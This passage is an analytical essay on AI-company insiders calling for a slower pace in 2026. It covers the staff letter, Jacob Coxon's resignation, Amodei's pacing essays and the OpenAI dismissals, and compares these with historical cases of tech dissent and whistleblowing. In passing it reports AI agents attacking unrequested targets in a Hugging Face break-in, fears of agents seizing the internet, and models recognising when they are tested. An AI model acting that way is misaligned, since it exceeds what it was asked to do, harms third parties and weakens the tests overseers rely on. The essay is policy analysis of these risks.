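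Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A slightly later copy lists 1,171, and Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported more than 1,300 by 9 September. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google; and Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

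The signers wanted people to have the option of slowing AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some reports blurred this difference. For example, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* described a petition asking the government to help "deliberately pace" AI development, but did not mention the tools for doing so.

Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers were allowing for the political situation. Anthropic had recently suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore already hold back a finished product, but that does not necessarily slow research inside a company, where an unreleased model can help build the next one.

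An example shows why the signers wanted tools and not just promises. Suppose two companies would each like both to slow down, but each thinks slowing down alone is the worst outcome. Neither can see what the other is training, so each has a reason to carry on in case the other cheats. If inspectors could reliably check both, each could slow down, then speed up again if the other broke its word. Anthropic had said, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". The signers of the July letter did not specify what the tools would be or who would use them.

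### Whether the letter was dissent

The letter only partly counts as ethical dissent. An Anthropic engineer who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive and with a position the company had published in June. The signers also addressed their request to the US government, so employers could endorse it without changing anything they did. The heads of three AI companies had likewise been able to endorse the 2023 warning about extinction without changing what their companies did. Signing may have taken more courage at Google and Meta, which are not reported to have endorsed the letter, although senior people at both signed it.

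Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Gao wanted an actual slowdown, which the letter had not requested. Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

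Schulman also gave the best reason for a letter mild enough for executives to sign, saying that it helped to create "common knowledge". A researcher or executive who privately favoured coordination could now see that many people at rival companies did too, and knew that those people could see the same. This may make a later agreement easier to reach, though the letter did not commit any of the signers to accept one.

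### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. His job had been to help build more capable models, though some outlets called him a safety researcher. In a thread on X on 8 September, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The opening post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

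Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf. He thought anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.

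He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions rather than stay quiet on the grounds that AI was "happening anyway".

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected companies under pressure to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also said that models now routinely recognised when they were being tested, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify continuing.

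He was therefore calling the decision to race irresponsible, and a colleague who accepted Anthropic's strategy could look at the same facts and disagree. But Coxon identified a weakness in that strategy. If a careful company should stay ahead because its rivals are careless, it has a reason to continue at almost any level of danger, as long as some rival seems worse.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no equity, because employees must stay for six months before any of it vests. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, so the thread was probably not an attempt to raise the value of those shares.

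### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

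Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align it, only methods that could "nudge" it towards better behaviour.

These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed. Both men still worked for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had little to gain by confirming his claim. The replies are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and surveys of researchers have shown how much such estimates depend on the question's wording. He also gave a longer period than Coxon, who had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of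 the decade.

Hirschman thought that people who leave an organisation tend to weaken the protest inside it. Here, a resignation drew attention to the subject, and two people who stayed made the resignation more credible. Neither Hubinger nor Marks is reported to have suffered for what they said. Their statements were fairly close to Anthropic's public position, though, so their experience does not show how the company would treat an employee who attacked one of its products or revealed a secret.

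### Amodei's plan for slowing down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been progressing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

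1. **Embedded evaluators:** companies give outside experts the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
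3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm the result, rather than halting training.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so pausing to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Yann LeCun had compared early work on safeguards to making jet engines safe before anyone had built one, but by Amodei's account,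 models were now advanced enough for that work to be useful.

However, the plan looks slow compared with the danger it is meant to prevent. If a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, there is very little time to negotiate with China. The only step Anthropic could take alone was to let observers in, and observers do not by themselves make a company train its models more slowly.

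David Robinson, who also resigned, argued against trial and error as a way of making AI safe. Programmers can learn from mistakes that are small enough to repair, but Parnas had pointed out in 1985 that the programmers of a missile shield would get no second attempt. Amodei's forecast was a reason to doubt that the next AI mistake would do little damage, even if, as defenders of trial and error could argue, the Hugging Face break-in did little damage and taught companies a lot.

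Amodei gave two reasons, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them. Anthropic had called for an option to pause in June, and Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, so he was moving in this direction before Coxon left. He took his essay's title from the letter and linked to it, which documents a connection between the two, although he was one of the letter's signers. Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

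### Who agreed and who objected

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owned the AI developer xAI, said publicly that Amodei was right. Altman promised to commit to similar outside oversight. He had been moving towards this view since the break-in, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, noted in a comment on the July letter that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported having the ability to slow down.

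President Trump rejected the warning on 13 September. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Even people who think the danger is real should answer his second point, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei's answer was that the United States should seek agreements with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) was more personal, saying that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". Its headline told him to "shut up and dribble", a taunt usually aimed at athletes who talk about politics.

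Other critics accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but did not trust the people running it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could worsen the risks, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader does gain if everyone slows down and keeps their places. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

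### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman promised more outside oversight, OpenAI fired three researchers on its safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an AI safety group (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

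The researchers disputed this, saying that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. On 9 October OpenAI defended its decision, saying an internal investigation had found violations and a "significant breach of trust".

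Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. A company may ask its staff to work with outside evaluators and still forbid them to pass on certain documents. It may also enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed their managers. To show retaliation, the researchers would need something like a message from a manager, or proof that colleagues had shared similar material without punishment. OpenAI would need to say what the researchers had shared, and whether anyone had authorised it, to show that it was merely enforcing its rules.

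Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 left outsiders with almost the same problem, since he too had shared a document with outside researchers and said he was really fired for his criticism. California's new whistleblower law might not help in a case like this, because it does not cover reports to an independent safety group.

Hubinger and Marks stated opinions in public, whereas OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of mishandling information. The different outcomes may therefore reflect what the researchers did, how the two companies treat critics, or both. But the dismissals do raise a problem for Altman's promise, because outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may be reluctant to help if they cannot tell which conversations could get them fired.

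### Pauses and new models

Both companies interrupted some of their work in the summer, but accounts differ on what they stopped. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, mentions only that the companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The difference matters because a company can stop testing how well a model hacks computers without slowing the training of its next model.

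Beatrice Nolan wrote that both companies had paused training partly in response to the concerns behind the July letter. Altman attributed the pause to the break-in, which is the better-documented cause. OpenAI's pause was short. The company told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, exactly a month after the letter appeared. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. This did not strictly contradict Amodei, who had said that progress would still seem fast. But he had set no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was developing models more slowly than it otherwise would have.

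Anthropic did act on the first step of Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which ruled out the temporary ban that Coxon had thought might be necessary. However, he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

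### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, 16 days after dismissing the fears about AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

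Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. An occasional auditor may see much less than someone who works beside the staff every day, so the value of the commitment depends on how much access each company gives. There is no public evidence that the staff letter or Coxon led Trump to sign. The letter's signers had also wanted an international effort, and the nearest thing to one was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. There is no documented link between the hotline and the letter.

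Coxon's clearest influence in Congress was on Senator Bernie Sanders. The day after the thread appeared, Sanders agreed with Coxon, noted that the people building AI admitted the danger, and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The promise can be traced to Coxon's warning, though Sanders had already called for AI regulation.

More moderate proposals had made more progress by December, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, each of which would let the government block dangerous models:

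| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei and many of the letter's signers wanted, but this does not show that its drafters got the ideas from them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei feared a much worse attack within 6 to 12 months.

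Anthropic lobbied for weaker rules than its chief executive's essays called for. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would reword the provision on state laws.

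In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. He said that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed about state laws and lawsuits. He was less impressed by Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices, because this also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence. The leaked bill suggests that outside critics had some influence on Anthropic's position, but there is no evidence that its staff caused the change.

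### When talk of slowing down becomes a legal risk

Competition law complicates any plan for companies to slow down together. If two car makers agreed to delay better engines, customers would lose the benefit of their rivalry, and a court might treat an agreement to delay better AI in much the same way. A March article in Lawfare argued that legal uncertainty, whether justified or not, discouraged AI companies from working together on safety. This problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

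Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, whereas Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers were complaining about what the leaders had said, not about Coxon.

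In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. They have reason to be wary, since companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could use the same meetings to protect their profits. But the subscribers' suit makes Amodei's concern harder to dismiss. Officials could reduce both risks by attending the talks or setting the limits themselves. A company can still slow down without an agreement with its competitors.

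### The share sale and the November statement

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. In September Beatrice Nolan reported that it was aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, but it had not listed by 18 November. No evidence connects the delay with Coxon or the staff letter. The planned sale does help explain why it was easier to agree than to comply. A company filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic will need enormous revenue to pay for them, and releasing new models more slowly could make that revenue harder to earn.

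On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

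The statement's main accusation closely resembles Coxon's, but there is no documented link between it and his resignation. The signers included outsiders such as Pinker, a psychologist, and some people who wanted AI to develop faster. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and someone who thinks Anthropic is ignoring it can both accuse the company of acting against its own warnings. The signatures are therefore much better evidence of how widely people doubted Anthropic's consistency than of what they wanted it to do.

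Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his November essay, arguing that a responsible company could reduce total risk by setting an example that competitors then had to follow. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He conceded that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

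## Which features went with influence and which with marginalization

Most of the insiders who called for more caution in 2026 kept their jobs and got part of what they wanted. That case alone is not enough to tell whether this was because of their fame, their numbers or the mildness of their requests, so the table compares it with the other eight. Where an argument ran for years, the scores describe one well-documented episode. "Dependence" means how much the dissenters could lose if their employer turned against them, and "cost" means how much the change would have cost whoever had to pay for it.

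| Case | Standing | Dependence | Acted together | Demand | Cost | Checkable evidence | Outside allies | Recent event | Outcome for the person | Gain for the demand | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiener's letter, 1947** | High | Low | No | Narrow | Low | Weak | Some | Yes | Kept standing | None | – |
| **Weizenbaum's book, 1976** | High | Low | No | Broad | High | Weak | Some | No | Kept post, lost some of his hearing | None | – |
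| **Parnas on missile defence, 1985** | High | Low | Partly | Broad | High | Fair | Yes | No | Kept standing | Partial | Unclear |
| **Google staff on Maven, 2018** | Mixed | High | Yes | Fairly narrow | Medium | Fair | Yes | Yes | Most kept their jobs | Large | No |
| **Face recognition audit, 2018** | Low | Low | Partly | Narrow | Low | Strong | Yes | No | Gained standing | Large | Yes |
| **Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21** | High | High | Partly | Mixed | High | Fair | Yes | No | Lost jobs, kept a hearing | Partial | Unclear |
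| **Hinton's warning, 2023** | High | Low | Partly | Broad | Low | Weak | Yes | Yes | Kept standing | Partial | So far |
| **Kokotajlo on OpenAI's exit terms, 2024** | Medium | High | Partly | Narrow | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Left, kept his shares | Large | So far |
| **Staff letter and Coxon, 2026** | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Mostly narrow | Low | Fair | Yes | Yes | Most came to no harm | Partial | Too early |

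### Scores that could go either way

Weizenbaum is hard to classify because he kept his tenured post while his relations with colleagues soured. *Suppression and dissent in science* defines suppression as discrediting or silencing a scientist in ways that violate accepted standards of scientific conduct, and calls it unusual. McCarthy's review was hostile, but those standards allow hostile reviews, and Weizenbaum answered it at length. Google's order to withdraw a paper it had already approved comes much closer to the definition.

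Parnas gets "partial" because he deserves only some of the credit for the missile defence panel's simpler designs. Wiener gets "none" because researchers took up his 1960 argument only decades later, and nobody changed a decision because of his letter. Hinton's "partial" is generous, since ChatGPT and two open letters also added to the pressure on governments to act in 2023.

The choice of episode matters most for military AI. A row for the Google employees who opposed classified Pentagon work in 2026 would show no gain. The 2026 row would also look worse if OpenAI fired its three safety researchers for their views, but the researchers and the company disagree about whether it did.

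### Fame and a secure job

Hinton is the best example of fame helping a cause. Wiener is the best counterexample, since both men were eminent and warned the public soon after a frightening new technology appeared, but only Hinton saw governments respond. Fame was not necessary either, as Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student when her audit led large companies to correct their software.

Fame was more consistently associated with career security. Wiener, Weizenbaum, Parnas and Hinton all kept their careers largely intact. But the first three had professorships and Hinton was past the usual retirement age, so secure positions may have protected them more than their reputations did. Ilya Sutskever, probably OpenAI's most eminent scientist, lost his seat on its board within days of voting to remove Sam Altman.

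A survey of environmental scientists also suggests that the employer matters. The Ecological Society of Australia asked 220 scientists in government, industry and universities whether anyone had suppressed their work, according to CSIRO Staff Association's *Australian scientists say logging, mining and climate advice is being suppressed* (2020). Suppression included blocking publication and changing findings before release. HR Career's *Local minds kept quiet* reports that 52 per cent of government scientists, 38 per cent of industry scientists and 9 per cent of university scientists said they faced restrictions. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate all three figures but would not easily explain why government scientists reported restrictions almost six times as often as academics.

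### Staff who are hard to replace

Belfield attributes the successes of AI activists up to 2019 partly to their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. AI companies could not easily replace their specialists. Estimates of the number of specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google also sold to the public, so bad publicity could hurt it more than it could hurt a company such as Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. But few of the staff belonged to unions.

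Project Maven fits this argument well. But in the same summer, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published letters about their companies' work with American immigration and border agencies, and Belfield describes the results as much less clear. Those companies hired from the same small pool of people, so scarcity cannot fully explain why Google gave way. Scarce staff also do not always use their power to restrain a company, as Altman's return to OpenAI showed.

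Belfield thought that a larger supply of graduates or a shift from research to more routine work could weaken this power. Top researchers were still scarce in 2025. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But a company can compete hard for a few researchers and still feel able to disappoint many engineers, as Google did when it ignored about 1,000 of its employees in 2026.

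AI that does research could weaken most employees' position further. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out. If people do all the work and share it equally, the company loses a tenth of its output. If AI systems do 80 per cent of the work and can carry on without the people who left, it loses only 2 per cent. But if every AI project still needs a person to choose the question and check the answer, the walkout stops a tenth of the projects, however much of the work is automated.

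The effect on bargaining power therefore depends on whether people remain a bottleneck. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, and Google's refusal in 2026 is weak evidence because it had other likely causes. Engineers whose tasks AI can finish unaided will probably lose their leverage first. The few people who decide what to train next may gain some, at least for a while, but their pay and shares also give them the most reason to stay quiet.

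### Narrow demands and cheap ones

OpenAI faced two narrow demands in May 2024. It quickly dropped exit terms that threatened former employees' vested shares, but never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Dropping the terms required little sacrifice, whereas keeping the promise would have taken computing power from other teams. The exit terms were also more embarrassing and easier to document, but how much OpenAI had to give up seems to have mattered more than how narrow the demand was.

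Demands that would cost a company little money can still fail. Gebru asked Google who had reviewed her paper and how. Answering would have cost almost nothing, but it would have reduced managers' control over what researchers published. A successful protest can also affect substantial business. The principles Google adopted after the Maven protest helped keep it out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, though Google might not have won the contract.

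Technology workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) said that colleagues were usually friendly but resisted anything that might delay a product launch. The researchers interviewed 25 people, 21 of them mainly involved in ethics work. They had contacted more than 150, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Ethics staff seldom had the authority to order a change, and frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships they relied on.

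Some of these workers succeeded by presenting an ethical problem as a fault in the product. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make something better. The face recognition audit succeeded in much the same way. This approach works less well when the ethical answer is not to build the product, as several interviewees had sometimes concluded.

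### Evidence, allies and incidents

The face recognition audit is the strongest case for checkable evidence, but Parnas's resignation is the strongest case against relying on it. The missile defence panel accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could fully test it, but the government carried on. Evidence that a problem exists doesn't show that the people in charge should put it ahead of their other aims.

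Companies may also demand better evidence of harm than of profit. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone prove this. Buolamwini and Gebru had an easier task, because they could count mistakes that had already happened.

Outside allies helped most when they had documents or legal power. Vox, for example, had OpenAI's exit papers. Lewis Mumford and Noam Chomsky supported Weizenbaum, but they had no secret contract to publish and no power to withdraw a laboratory's grant. Nine members of Congress supported Gebru, but she did not get her job back.

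The British study *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) also found that the recipient of a complaint matters. It examined the records of 868 people who had raised a concern at work and called an advice line. Most often, nothing happened. Only 16.1 per cent believed their first attempt had led to a serious investigation, rising to 24.7 per cent for the second. Regulators seemed more effective than most other recipients, especially when people went to them after trying someone else. People whose first complaint succeeds have little reason to call an advice line, so the figures understate how effective whistleblowing is. Insiders who worry about lawful AI development often have no regulator to call.

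A recent incident makes people pay attention, but they may draw the opposite lesson from the one the dissenter intended. Opponents of police face recognition benefited most from a recent incident. Amazon gave in to them within weeks of George Floyd's death in 2020, when they had a simple remedy ready that a company could adopt immediately. Wiener's letter changed nothing, although he wrote it only 17 months after Hiroshima. In 1947 many officials saw the atomic bomb as a reason to build missiles before the Soviet Union did.

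### Gebru's two papers

Two of Gebru's papers come closest to a controlled comparison. The 2018 audit raised her standing, and the 2020 paper on language models led to her dismissal. Both papers criticised commercial AI, had a leading co-author from outside her company, and appeared in the same conference series. Her sex, race and technical ability had not changed, so none of these alone can explain the difference. They could still have mattered in combination with something that did change, for example if managers were less willing to tolerate open defiance from a black woman.

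The obvious explanation is that she criticised other companies in 2018 and her own employer in 2020. That is only partly right, because she worked for Microsoft when the audit came out, although Microsoft had no chance to stop research she had done as a student. There were other differences too:

- Microsoft could answer the audit by training its program on more varied faces. Google would have had to rethink the larger and larger language models that it was building into its search engine.
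- The audit reported error rates that anyone with the photographs could check. The later paper drew on other people's research and included predictions and a disputed estimate of energy use.
- In 2020 Gebru was a manager who set conditions for staying and told colleagues in an email to stop writing diversity documents. She is not known to have done anything similar at Microsoft.

Her conduct cannot explain Google's order to withdraw the paper, because the order came first. Her team's earlier successes help to separate the other explanations because they happened at the same company, which had accepted criticism that did not threaten its plans. The most likely reason for the order is therefore that the paper challenged an important line of business, although managers may also have sincerely thought the paper was poor.

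Google's reason for dismissing Gebru is harder to isolate. Nicholas Carlini also complained to hundreds of Google colleagues about interference with a paper on language models, and is not known to have suffered for it. But he set no conditions for staying, and he is a man, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether Google was punishing Gebru for her ultimatum, her email or her defiance as a black woman.

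### How often dissenters suffer

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as a warning. Research on whistleblowers in general suggests that what happened to her is common among people who become well known but much less common among those who only report a problem at work.

Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered career damage. Another 17 to 30 per cent ended up better off professionally. These figures are ranges because some information was missing. All 30 whistleblowers had exposed something, so the sample excludes people whose warnings had no effect.

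In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used shareholder lawsuits to find 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17 per cent, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent), partly because they came across evidence in their ordinary work. If AI takes over much of that work, fewer people will be placed to notice anything wrong.

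In 82 per cent of the cases in which the employee's name was known, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure is based on the employees' own accounts, and it leaves out the 45 per cent of cases in which the employee stayed unidentified, often to avoid such treatment.

Surveys of ordinary workers find much lower rates of reprisal. Trygstad and Ødegård (2019) surveyed 3,955 people for *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*. Sixteen per cent had seen something at work in the past year that ought to have been stopped, and just over half of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 19 per cent suffered reprisals, 33 per cent got a positive reaction, and 39 per cent said reporting had helped put things right. In seven Norwegian surveys since 2006, the share suffering reprisals ranged from 7 to 25 per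 cent. But Norwegian law protects whistleblowers, and the most common complaint was about destructive management. Such a complaint threatens a company much less than a claim that its main product is too dangerous to build.

Reported rates of retaliation depend as much on how retaliation is defined as on who is sampled. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* describes research covering 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. It found that 81.6 per cent of whistleblowers suffered some repercussion, but only 42 per cent were treated unfairly. A campaigner and a company could therefore give opposite impressions while quoting the same research accurately.

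Researchers agree more widely that the situation matters more than the whistleblower's character. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and concluded that circumstances were probably the best predictors of retaliation. They also found that personal and other characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. An AI researcher's promise to speak up if things get bad enough is therefore a poor guide to whether they will.

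Formal rules do not reliably change those circumstances. In *Do Institutional Arrangements Matter for a More Friendly Whistleblowing Environment?*, Trygstad, Ødegård and Engelstad (2026) found from surveys in Denmark, England, Ireland and Norway that neither collective agreements nor whistleblowing procedures affected managers' attitudes. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act worked. Financial rewards did seem to matter. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?* describes a later study in which a measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22 per cent at companies newly exposed to a law that pays whistleblowers. These rewards come out of penalties, so someone who reports a danger that breaks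 no law receives nothing.

### What nine remembered cases can prove

The three large gains in the table all came from fairly narrow demands that were not very expensive to meet and had outside allies. The gains that lasted were also in the companies' interest, since accurate software is easier to sell and OpenAI could hardly restore its exit terms without another scandal. Google's promise not to build weapons depended on the company continuing to want it, and rivals were soon earning money from the work it had given up.

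This pattern is plausible, but the table is a weak test of it. Eight features, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and nine cases can show at most nine of those combinations. Demands that are easy to meet also tend to be narrow, so few cases have one feature without the other. Anyone who scores a case already knows how it ended, and may be tempted to call a demand narrow because it succeeded.

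A feature could match the successes perfectly by chance. Suppose that three of nine demands succeed and that an irrelevant feature is present in exactly three cases. The chance that they are the same three is 1 in 84. With eight such features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 9 per cent, and adjusting doubtful scores could raise it. It is also easy to think of new features after seeing the results. For example, in all three successes a single company could grant the demand without waiting for a government or a competitor. That may well be important, but because the idea came from these nine cases, it has to be tested on others.

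A single case can refute a sweeping claim. Wiener's case shows that fame does not guarantee influence, and Buolamwini's shows that a dissenter can gain influence without it, but neither shows how much fame usually helps. The best evidence about causes comes from dated records within a case, such as the emails in Gebru's. Such records can help explain one company's decision, but not how often other companies would do the same.

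To estimate that, researchers would need to find dissenters before knowing what became of them. They could ask staff at AI companies the questions used in the Norwegian surveys: whether they had seen anything in the past year that should have been stopped, whether they had reported it, and what happened next. The sample would then include people whose managers listened and people who said nothing.
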